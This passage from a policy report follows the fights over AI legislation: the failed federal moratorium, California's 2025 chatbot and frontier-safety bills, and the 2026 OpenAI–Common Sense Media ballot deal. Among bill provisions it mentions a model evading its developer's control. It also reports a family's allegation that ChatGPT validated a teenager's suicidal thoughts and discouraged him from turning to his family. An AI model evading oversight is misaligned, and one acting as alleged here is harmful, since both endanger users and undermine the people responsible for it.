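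Evangelicals' reasons for opposing the ban are less clear. The Markup names the National Association of Evangelicals among the opponents, along with the Teamsters union and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that evangelical scepticism comes from the belief that God gave humans a special place which nothing else should take. That belief is closer to a worry about superhuman AI than to one about chatbots. But Steinhauser was describing a general attitude, which may not be why evangelical groups opposed the ban.

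The catastrophic-risk camp had a lot to lose. New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, a frontier safety bill awaiting the governor's signature, and California was considering SB 53. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued against the moratorium in The New York Times, and Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the company's lobbying had annoyed the White House. But in the last two days of the fight, the camp's groups argued mostly about how the moratorium would affect children and singers.

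### What changed Blackburn's mind

Less than a day after the deal, people were giving different accounts of why it collapsed. At 9:55 on Sunday evening, the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, published a short analysis of the wording. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) pointed out that a comma separated the burden test from the list of exempt laws, which suggested that the test applied to the whole list and not just to its last item. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects artists from AI imitations of their voices, falls almost entirely on AI companies, so it would probably fail a test of disproportionate burden. The laws on child sexual abuse material might fail too. The exemptions Blackburn had negotiated might therefore not protect the laws she cared about, and companies could challenge those laws in court.

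On Monday a coalition of more than 130 organisations sent the same objection to Senate leaders. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, this letter appears to have prompted the reversal, and Blackburn walked away when Cruz refused to delete the burden clause. *Marsha Blackburn* (Chow, 2025) also attributes the reversal to loud criticism, especially from people working on children's online safety.

Nguyen credits two populists, the podcaster Steve Bannon and the lawyer Mike Davis. They spent Monday urging Bannon's audience to call senators, and Davis counted 9,000 contacts from 3,000 people. Bannon also spoke to Blackburn and promised support if she dropped the deal, while Davis pressed the White House to stay silent. Trump never publicly endorsed the deal, although Cruz said the president had privately called it "a terrific agreement". Blackburn's office denies that Bannon persuaded her. Bannon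 and Davis have an interest in taking credit, but Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, whose own allies could have claimed the victory, told Nguyen their version was basically right.

These explanations overlap. Bannon and Davis made Arnold and Bullock's point more bluntly when they attacked the compromise on air for a loophole that would end legal protections for "kids and content creators". The populists seem to have had the most influence on other Republicans, for whom a flood of calls made it risky to vote for the ban and the president's silence made it safe to vote against it.

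Federalism explains why the opposition was so wide, and in particular why Republican governors would defy their own president. It doesn't explain why Blackburn turned against the compromise on Monday, because it took just as much power from the states on Sunday, when she supported it. The music industry's influence is a better explanation. Nashville's country music business had championed the ELVIS Act, which was also the clearest example of a law the exemptions failed to protect, and Blackburn announced her candidacy for governor of Tennessee in August. Child safety and music together determined her terms, and it's probably impossible to say which mattered more.

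In the last week of June, Garcia wrote to Ashley Moody, a Florida senator, that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity", and referred to the death of her son Sewell (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). She also objected to the loss of ways to hold companies accountable (Harrison Dupré, *Mother of Teen Who Died By Suicide After Interacting with Chatbots*). Blackburn made her deal with Cruz after Garcia sent the letter, so the letter can't by itself account for what happened on Monday. In the floor remarks that Brown and O'Brien quote, Blackburn spoke of "protecting children in the virtual space" and named no child.

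Garcia was also part of an older campaign. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that helped organise the coalition, offered to put reporters in touch with "parent survivors" (MacKenzie, *Coalition of Kids Safety, Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Block Moratorium*). Many such parents had entered politics through the fight over social media. One of their groups, ParentsSOS, campaigns for the Kids Online Safety Act and thanked Blackburn warmly after the vote.

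Adam Raine's death, the best-known death linked to ChatGPT, played no part because the public had not yet heard of it. His parents did not sue OpenAI until 26 August, eight weeks after the Senate voted.

### What the compromise would have left standing

If the exemptions had worked as Blackburn intended, states could have kept regulating what chatbots say to children, but not the most capable models themselves. News From The States noted that the draft still banned laws aimed at AI models and decision-making systems, and the RAISE Act and SB 53 are both laws of this kind. None of the exemptions covered a duty to assess or reduce catastrophic risks.

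For about a day, the pivotal senator had accepted a bargain that kept child-safety laws and froze frontier safety laws. She left it because she came to doubt that it would protect the child-safety laws, and there is no sign that the freeze on frontier safety laws troubled her. Transformer concluded, bleakly for the catastrophic-risk camp, that a moratorium limited to laws like SB 1047, California's vetoed bill on extreme risks, would probably have passed.

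That bet is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it, but the Senate never voted on a ban confined to frontier laws, and Hawley and Paul might have opposed that too. Most of the state laws the industry complained about had nothing to do with extreme risks, so it would have gained much less from the narrower ban, and the sponsors might not have fought as hard for it.

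The word "froze" also needs qualifying, because the ban would have bound only states that took a share of the $500 million, a small sum for California or New York. The 130 groups predicted that many states with AI laws would turn the money down. They worried that states that accepted it and then broke the terms might lose broadband money they had already won. Cantwell warned that the commerce secretary could force states into the deal by threatening all of their broadband funding. If she was wrong, California and New York, which had the most important frontier bills, could have avoided the ban by declining the money.

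The compromise, which its sponsors presented as protecting children, may also have made it harder for families to sue. The earlier Senate text had exempted "generally applicable" laws, which include the common law of negligence that families use in these lawsuits. Under the compromise, those laws had to pass the burden test too. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, thought this made the compromise "dangerously worse" than the original, because a company could argue that a negligence claim burdened its AI system too heavily. The R Street Institute disagreed in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, reading the new language as a clarification that only named some laws already safe under the general exemption. A court might have sided with R Street, but a parent in Garcia's position would have had to litigate the point first.

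### The defense bill and the executive order

The child-safety advocates' victory also set them back on the Kids Online Safety Act. IAPP reported that leaders of both commerce committees were frustrated with Blackburn, and it judged the bill much less likely to advance as a result. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who had put the moratorium into the House bill, promised to try again.

House Republican leaders made the next attempt in November, when they proposed attaching preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. They announced the plan on 19 November, the day of a House hearing on the risks of chatbots. *Banning AI Regulation Will Endanger American Kids* (2025), an opinion article, called the timing "ghoulish". By then the Raines had sued and testified, and opponents had new cases to cite.

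Much of the summer coalition returned. UnHerd (2025) counted Bannon, Hawley, Paul and the governors of California, Florida and Arkansas among the opponents. On 25 November, 36 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders about risks to children and older people, citing recent incidents of "inappropriate or harmful interactions" between AI and users. In its summary of the letter, the National Association of Attorneys General lists the kinds of state law worth saving, including rules on deepfakes, spam calls, rent-setting software and disclosure of AI. The list omits frontier safety laws, although California had enacted one, SB 53, two months earlier and its attorney general signed the letter.

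After the attempt failed, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. The order can't repeal state laws, but it directs federal officials to put pressure on states (Federal Register, 2025). The attorney general must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary must publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on that list can lose some of their broadband funding. Two White House advisers must also draft a proposal for Congress to preempt state laws that conflict with the administration's policy.

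The order's exception for child safety applies only to that last task. Under section 8(b), the advisers may not propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety protections, on AI compute and data center infrastructure, on a state's own purchase and use of AI, or on other topics to be decided later. No such exception limits the task force, the list of onerous laws or the funding conditions. The exception also doesn't bind Congress, which can still preempt state laws on these topics. The mention of compute appears to concern buildings and power supply, since it is listed with data centers and permitting, so it probably wouldn't protect a frontier safety law merely because that law contains a compute threshold.

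Two critics of the order disagreed about how much the exception would protect states. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Well, At Least the Anti-States' Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, expected officials to treat it as a guide to the whole order, because suing a state over a child-protection law would look terrible and the government doesn't have enough staff to challenge every state AI law. Pfefferkorn predicted that states could regulate chatbots for children without federal interference, even if their laws technically conflicted with another part of the order. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a campaign group, read the text more literally. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?*, its lawyers warned that a state with a child-safety law could still face a lawsuit or lose hundreds of millions of dollars. NCOSE is right that the order permits this,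 but Pfefferkorn was predicting that officials wouldn't dare to do it.

Federal officials would be more willing to challenge frontier AI laws than child safety laws. Pfefferkorn named the broad AI governance laws of California and Colorado as the most likely targets. The order also tells the commerce secretary to identify laws that may unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose information, and laws like SB 53 rely mainly on disclosure. The White House's recommendations to Congress, published in March 2026, listed protecting children first.

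### The four tests

The moratorium was an industry-friendly idea from 2024, meant to prevent rules, and did not originate in any incident. A publicized death could therefore only give members of Congress a reason to vote against it. The states' rights argument did not originate in an incident either, and Republicans would have made it about almost any subject.

The ban's text changed twice, each time gaining exceptions that included child safety. The compromise of 29 June added exemptions for children's online safety, and the December order included a list of exceptions that was missing from a draft leaked in November. Neither change protected frontier safety laws. Blackburn's long-standing priorities are enough to explain the June change without any chatbot case. The December change has a stronger link to such cases. Tech Policy Press' *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids,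 Artists and Communities* calls the order's promise to protect children a political concession after two defeats in Congress, and Pfefferkorn connects the exception to the teenage suicides that had made chatbots the most pressing topic in online child safety.

Garcia cited the incidents directly, while the 130 groups wrote more generally of lives "irreparably altered – and lost". Their letter did not mention catastrophic risk. One of the closest things to an argument about frontier AI came from Greene, who wrote that nobody knew what AI would be able to do within a decade, in a post quoted in the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025).

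The coalition gained members more than its members changed their views. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, signed the June letter alongside the NAACP, Data & Society (a research institute that studies technology's social effects) and dozens of groups founded by parents. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation did much of the organising. *Bridging the Gap* had argued for this sort of agreement, in which people support one policy for different reasons, but here the shared policy was opposition to the ban. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which belongs to the present-harms camp, remarked in the institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era* that it is "easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want". Common Sense Media and its allies turned down the June compromise because its exemption for children looked defective.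 That summer nobody offered them an exemption that would have worked, so they never had to choose between protecting their own laws and protecting those of their new partners.

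## Three California bills in one session, 2025

While Congress argued over whether states could regulate AI, California's legislature was working on three AI bills. SB 243 set duties for operators of companion chatbots, covering users of all ages. AB 1064 would have barred operators from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the chatbots met a strict safety standard. SB 53 dealt with catastrophic risks from the most capable models. All three reached Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, in mid-September, about three weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. He signed SB 53 on 29 September. On 13 October he signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

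The same legislators and the same governor handled all three, so differences between states can't explain why the bills fared differently.

### How SB 243 lost its audits

Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator from San Diego, presented SB 243 as a response to Sewell Setzer's death. His statement in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), prepared for an April hearing, refers to "a teenager in Florida". The bill required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, the technique that keeps people playing slot machines. Every user would see a notice that the chatbot was not human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Operators would need a protocol for users who mentioned suicide, and would report each year how often users had expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the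 chatbot had raised the subject itself. Outside auditors would check operators' compliance.

The July version, described in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), still contained all of this. On 4 September, nine days after the Raines sued, the Assembly took much of it out, including the audits and the rule on rewards. The amendments "significantly narrow" the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025), a briefing for senators before their final vote. Under the amendments, adults get a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, and only users the operator knows to be minors get the three-hourly reminder. The amendments also exempt certain video game characters and smart speakers.

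The annual report changed too. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires operators to report how often they referred users to crisis services, but no longer how often a chatbot brought up suicide. California will therefore collect the kind of count OpenAI uses in the Raine case (how often ChatGPT told Adam to seek help) but not the kind his family uses (how often ChatGPT mentioned suicide).

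One change made SB 243 stricter. The July text required a protocol for "addressing" suicidal thoughts that a user expressed, while the final text requires one for preventing the chatbot from producing suicidal content. The right to sue also survived, although trade groups wanted only the attorney general to enforce the bill. As well as regulating chatbots' content and design, SB 243 therefore lets anyone injured by a violation claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

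Summaries of the law give different effective dates. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) gives 1 July 2027, but the statute applies that date only to the annual reports. It sets no date for the other duties, so they took effect under the state's default rule on 1 January 2026, the same day as SB 53.

### Why the bill's supporters and opponents changed places

Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support for SB 243 days before the final votes. In letters obtained by Lima-Strong (2025) for *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, they objected to the loss of the audits and to the new exemptions. Tech Oversight thought the bill now set "the lowest possible bar". The pediatricians feared that it would mislead parents into thinking their children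 were safe, and that other states would copy it. Advocates also disliked the condition that an operator must know a user is a minor. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight*, this condition makes it easier for a company to claim that it didn't know.

These groups could leave because they had a stronger bill to support, AB 1064, which Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called "the bill that matters". Without it, they might well have accepted the amendments.

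AB 1064 also helps explain why industry groups moved the other way and came to support SB 243. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, had opposed SB 243. After the amendments, it told CalMatters that the bill would make children safer without "creating an overbroad ban on AI products", plainly a reference to AB 1064. The Chamber of Progress, whose funders include Google, Apple and Amazon, also came to support the bill. Lima-Strong reports that several such groups backed SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064. CCIA may not have followed the changes very closely, since its *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025) still says that SB 243 bans addictive rewards, which the enacted law does not do.

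Some opponents did not change their position. TechNet, another trade group, kept its objections to both chatbot bills. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argued that a rule about suicide content regulates speech by subject, which American courts allow only when the rule is narrow and serves a compelling purpose. It conceded that preventing suicide is probably such a purpose, but said the word "protocol" was too vague.

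Padilla defended the compromise by pointing out that a bill protects nobody until a governor signs it. Two people familiar with the talks told Lima-Strong that Newsom's office had been consulted on the amendments, and Padilla said he had worked "very collaboratively" with the office. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 1, and the Senate accepted the changes 33 to 3, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025).

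### AB 1064 and the veto

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, wrote AB 1064. Common Sense Media sponsored it, which in California means that an outside group promotes a bill and often helps draft it. The bill began as a broad measure on AI and children. According to Axios, the first version would have required developers to classify their systems by the risk to children, banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots and social scoring for minors, and required a parent's written consent before a company trained a model on a child's data. Only the chatbot provisions remained in the final version. The sponsors said that Bauer-Kahan had accepted amendments narrowing the bill because of the state's budget problems.

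The final bill would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour. This included encouraging self-harm, violence, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol use. It also included having sexual conversations, offering unsupervised therapy, discouraging a child from seeking help, and putting agreement with the user above accuracy or the child's safety. Until 2027, the ban would have applied only when the operator knew that the user was a child. After that, the operator would have had to determine on reasonable grounds that the user was not a child. The attorney general, an injured child, or the child's parents could have sued.

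In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), Newsom accepted that "a handful of disturbing instances" created a duty to act, and presented SB 243 as the response. He objected that AB 1064 was so broad that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI, and argued that teenagers have to learn to use these systems safely. He promised to work on a new bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

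This was close to the industry's own argument, which had some merit. A generative model writes each reply anew, so a developer can make bad answers rare but can hardly show that the model is incapable of giving one. CCIA and its allies argued that weight-loss advice may help one teenager and encourage an eating disorder in another, and that the model has no way to tell them apart. They also asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who wants to know whether Santa is real, if it isn't allowed to put the child's beliefs above the facts. They said companies facing lawsuits over such answers would bar minors altogether.

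Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill would still have allowed educational tools, and its definition of a companion chatbot partly supports her. A chatbot counted as a companion only if it remembered the user, asked unprompted questions about feelings, and kept up a conversation about personal matters. A company could have switched off the emotional questions for under-18s and still helped them with homework. CCIA denied that a model and its chatbot could be separated like this, but companies already change what a chatbot does without retraining the underlying model. Newsom's phrase "total ban" was therefore an overstatement for chatbots in general, though about right for true companions. Megan Garcia had asked for roughly that kind of ban.

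The trade groups also had a constitutional objection. CCIA's *Floor Alert* (2025) compares the bill to a California law on violent video games that the Supreme Court struck down in 2011 because minors, too, have a right to receive information. Newsom doesn't use this argument in his message.

Bauer-Kahan accused Newsom of siding with "Big Tech" over bereaved families, according to *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Steyer blamed the technology lobby in Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Meta spent nearly $5 million on lobbying in Sacramento in 2025 and Google more than $3 million, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules*. Both listed AB 1064 among their bills, but they listed others too, so nobody can tell how much they spent on this one. The spending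 also can't explain much by itself, because the same companies' trade groups opposed SB 53, which Newsom signed. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media was more cautious than Steyer and told Axios that his side needed to better understand the governor's concerns. The group promised to try again in 2026, and soon turned to a ballot measure.

### Where SB 53 came from

SB 53 grew out of the veto of SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. SB 1047 covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence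 Systems Act* (2024), companies that operate computing clusters would also have had to check whether a customer meant to train a model of this size.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, though he agreed that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He then set up an expert working group under Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The process that led to SB 53 was therefore under way before Garcia sued Character.AI that October, and before the American public had heard of a suicide linked to a chatbot.

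Wiener started again cautiously with SB 53, which in April 2025 only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The working group published its final report in June and recommended transparency, incident reporting and stronger protection for whistleblowers. In July, before the Raines sued, Wiener rewrote the bill to include duties of this kind. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* connects this change to the report.

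SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, including that of its affiliates.

- Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, stating such things as its intended uses. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It may not punish safety staff who report catastrophic risks.
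- A large frontier developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. It mostly requires practices that the leading laboratories had adopted voluntarily, which is one reason Anthropic gave for supporting it.

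SB 53 does not restrict computing power, since crossing its threshold only triggers duties to publish and report. It leaves out the SB 1047 controls that came closest to a restriction, which were the checks on customers of computing clusters and the ban on releasing dangerous models. Its only provision on the supply of computing is the plan for CalCompute, which would increase that supply.

SB 53 also doesn't cover a death like Adam Raine's. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so separate suicides would not qualify no matter how many there were. The model must also have done something specific, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. One death can count as a critical safety incident only if it results from a loss of control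 over the model or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Amendments in early September also weakened SB 53. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), legislators dropped the independent audits planned to start in 2030, raised the $100 million revenue threshold, and cut the $10 million maximum penalty. Industry groups then complained that the bill covered too few companies. They pointed to DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer with a powerful model, and to the working group's warning against thresholds based on company size.

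They had a point about consistency, because Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models and then signed SB 53, which did the same but demanded less. In both years he rejected the bill that could have kept a product off the market and accepted one that relied mainly on disclosure and protocols. That pattern fits his decisions better than any explanation based on teenagers' deaths, since he vetoed AB 1064 despite those stories and signed SB 53 without a victim's story behind it.

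### The four tests

SB 243 followed the Setzer case, as its author said. AB 1064 and SB 53 were already in progress months before the Raine lawsuit. AB 1064 began with a much wider set of worries about children, and SB 53 grew out of a dispute about catastrophic risk.

Of the three bills, AB 1064 probably shows the clearest influence of the Raine lawsuit. On 29 August, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), the bill's definition of a companion chatbot required it to maintain "a persona that offers companionship" or claim to provide therapy. ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant, might have fallen outside that definition. A week later, the office described a new definition based on what a chatbot does. According to the legislature's later analysis, the new definition covers the version of ChatGPT that Adam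 Raine used. The new list of forbidden behaviour also resembles his parents' complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and encouraged him to drink.

The resemblance doesn't prove that the lawsuit inspired the change. The legislature said the definition was meant to match a New York law, and researchers had already reported chatbots giving teenagers advice on drugs and dieting. If it did, the lawsuit may have hurt the bill, because a definition that covered ChatGPT made it easier for opponents to warn that teenagers would lose general-purpose AI.

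SB 243 mostly became weaker after the lawsuit. SB 53 gained no chatbot clause.

The lawsuit didn't decide any vote on passage either. AB 1064 had already passed the Assembly 59–12 in June, and it passed again 60–8 in September. Three Republicans, Leticia Castillo, Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez, switched from no to yes, and three other opponents did not vote. Bauer-Kahan told Lima-Strong that the outcry over the cases had helped, but the bill was also much narrower by then. The Senate passed it 31–6. SB 53 lost votes as it expanded, going from 37–0 in May, when it was still a small bill, to 29–8 in the final Senate vote recorded in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

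Backers of the chatbot bills repeatedly cited publicized harms to individuals. Adam Billen of Encode names Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer in Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025). Newsom, signing SB 243, spoke of "truly horrific and tragic examples" in his office's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025).

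The case for SB 53 was different, even though Encode co-sponsored it. In the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), another co-sponsor, the Secure AI Project, relies on the working group's report and its warnings about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The Assembly committee's long discussion of risks mentions people's bonds with chatbots only as a possible tool of mass persuasion. Encode was using the families' stories that same week to argue for AB 1064, but its allies evidently saw no use for them in the argument for SB 53.

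**Who joined or left?** The table combines the legislature's lists of supporters and opponents with press reports. A dash means no recorded position.

| Group | SB 243 | AB 1064 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Supported, then withdrew | Sponsor | Supported |
| Tech Oversight California | Supported, then withdrew | Supported | Supported |
| Mothers Against Media Addiction | Supported, then withdrew | Supported | Supported |
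| American Academy of Pediatrics, California | Supported, then withdrew | Supported | – |
| Encode | – | Supported | Co-sponsor |
| Future of Life Institute | – | – | Supported |
| Redwood Research (AI safety research) | – | – | Supported |
| Anthropic | – | – | Supported |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Opposed | – | – |
| CCIA | Opposed, then supported | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Supported after amendments | Opposed | Opposed |
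| TechNet | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |

AB 1064's coalition grew fastest. The Senate's analysts listed seven supporters on 29 August and 23 on 8 September, and Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025) counts nearly 70 two weeks later. The Raine case surely helped recruit supporters, but so did the deadline, since advocates collect signatures when a bill nears a vote.

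Support between the two camps ran mostly in one direction, from AB 1064's backers to SB 53. Of the 23 groups that backed AB 1064 by 8 September, eight also appear among SB 53's supporters, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, although SB 53 does nothing specifically for children. Of the groups mainly concerned with catastrophe that supported SB 53, only Encode, which works in both camps, was on AB 1064's list. The Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project were not. Absence from the list doesn't imply opposition, and some of these groups rarely take positions on consumer products. Still, Common Sense Media supported SB 53 in the weeks when its own bill, AB 1064, badly needed supporters, and most of the groups focused on catastrophe did not support AB 1064 in return.

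## The agreement between OpenAI and Common Sense Media, 2026

After Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Common Sense Media tried to take the bill's ideas to voters. In California, a group that collects enough signatures can put a proposed law on the ballot without the legislature or the governor. Within three months, Common Sense Media was campaigning with OpenAI, which Adam Raine's parents were suing over his death. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* notes that OpenAI's lobbyists had also opposed AB 1064.

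### From two rival measures to one

Jim Steyer filed the first initiative on 22 October 2025, nine days after the veto, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*. The initiative went further than AB 1064. The Legislative Analyst's Office's official summary, *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025), describes a ban on offering minors any companion chatbot capable of encouraging various harmful behaviours, a public database of AI products with summaries of their audits, and state penalties of $25,000 per violation. Harmed children could have sued AI and social media companies for up to three times their losses, or for $5,000 per violation up to $1 million per child, whichever was greater.

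OpenAI filed its own initiative on 5 December. According to Ballotpedia (2025), it would have required a notice that the chatbot is AI, a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and an annual report to the state. SB 243 already required much the same. Each initiative stipulated that the one with more "yes" votes would win, according to CalMatters (2026), so Steyer's measure could have won a majority and still lost to OpenAI's milder one.

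On 9 January 2026 the two organisations announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the measure's author. The filed text, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), formally amended what was apparently OpenAI's initiative, not Steyer's.

The sponsors needed 546,651 signatures and planned to start collecting them in February. That month, other child-safety groups attacked the deal, and Common Sense Media put the initiative on hold after meeting with them. The sponsors turned to the legislature instead, supported by a new political committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. OpenAI pledged $10 million and was the committee's only funder as of April.

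In March the coalition asked child-safety groups to endorse a list of fairly uncontroversial priorities. Some of them said they hadn't known how deeply OpenAI was involved, and at least two withdrew when they found out. The same month, another group of organisations wrote to OpenAI to demand that it withdraw the initiative. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, noted that at least seven families were by then suing the company over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. "A company with this record does not get to write the rules," the letter said. The initiative never went to a vote.

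### How the joint measure differed from AB 1064

The table compares the joint measure with AB 1064 and the June 2026 version of SB 1119, the bill that eventually replaced it.

| | AB 1064 (vetoed) | Joint initiative | SB 1119, June text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main restriction | No companion chatbot for minors if it could foreseeably do listed harm | Reasonable steps to reduce risks | Measures that prevent listed behaviour, plus default time limits |
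| Who could enforce the new duties | Attorney general, injured children, parents | Attorney general only | Public prosecutors, injured children, parents |
| How a company learns a user's age | Actual knowledge until 2027, then a reasonable determination | Its own age estimation, or a signal from the device or app store | Mainly a signal from the device or app store |
| Later changes by the legislature | Simple majority | Two-thirds of each house, and only to further the measure's purposes | Simple majority |

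The joint measure dropped AB 1064's ban, which would have applied regardless of the precautions a company had taken. It required only "reasonable and proportionate" precautions, which addressed Newsom's objection that AB 1064 might shut teenagers out of AI. It also covered conversational AI systems in general, so there was less doubt that ChatGPT was included.

Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026), who represented eight child-safety and technology-accountability groups, sent legislators the fullest criticism on 4 February. They first criticized the definition of "severe harm", which covered only significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, and so excluded severe depression that a chatbot had caused in a child. The risk assessments and the alerts to parents did depend on this definition. But Bennett, Haworth and colleagues overstated its role when they wrote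 that it "underpins the entire initiative", because the text separately required steps against explicit sexual content, content that promotes eating disorders, and replies designed to isolate a child from family. The drafters did weaken those duties by requiring each company to do only what was reasonable given the risks it had itself documented.

The critics cared most about what the measure said on lawsuits. Families could still have sued over the duties in SB 243, but not over any of the new ones, so a parent could not have sued a company for skipping its risk assessment. The attorney general could have sought $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct, compared with the $25,000 in Steyer's first version. The measure also said that it did not stop a child or parent from seeking damages under other state laws, provided they acted as individuals and not as part of a class. Bennett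 and colleagues read this as a ban on class actions, which the clause doesn't state outright but a court might well have inferred. The clause would not have ended the Raines' suit, which is an individual one.

The initiative's age rules were stricter than AB 1064's in one way, since they would have made companies estimate every user's age without waiting until 2027. The objection to them concerned AB 1043, a 2025 law under which parents enter a child's age bracket on a phone or computer and apps must rely on it. The initiative would have let companies use their own estimates instead.

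Some other objections were weaker. Bennett and colleagues thought an exemption for systems "used solely for commercial purposes" might cover ChatGPT, which seems unlikely because millions of people use it at home. They also suggested that OpenAI would be exempt from the privacy rules as a nonprofit, although a for-profit company runs its commercial business.

John Bennett, director of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, was most worried about the two-thirds rule. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, he warned that legislators could not "just come back and change this in a year or two". Legislators could probably have reached two-thirds, which is 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, since AB 1064 had passed with 60 and 31. The harder condition was that any change had to further the measure's purposes, because a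 company could ask a court to strike down a stricter law that did not. The initiative would not have affected SB 53 or any other frontier safety law, since it amended only the chapter of state law that SB 243 had created.

### The defence of the deal

Common Sense Media did not answer these points one by one. It told KQED, in a report LAist also carried, that no state would have a stronger law on young people's use of AI, whether voters or legislators approved it. Steyer presented the deal as strategy and said he would use any political tool that got children and parents most of what he wanted. On a joint call that Government Technology reported, speakers from both organisations said they had learned from the failure of AB 1064, and Steyer compared the protections to seat belts that children needed immediately.

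Newsom could not have vetoed a ballot measure, so the veto doesn't fully explain the compromise. Steyer's original initiative faced a rival measure designed to cancel it and an opponent rich enough to fund a long campaign. The deal removed both problems and got OpenAI to accept independent audits and age estimation, neither of which appears in Ballotpedia's description of the company's December filing. Bennett still found the timing odd. He said advocates usually file something very strong and then bargain it down with legislators, but Steyer had bargained with the company first.

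OpenAI's motives are less clear. Some advocates guessed it feared a ban like Australia's, which keeps children under 16 off social media. Bennett suspected it wanted rules the legislature would find hard to tighten. Both may be true. OpenAI was also being sued over a teenager's death, so it had an obvious interest in a respected ally.

### The bills that replaced the initiative

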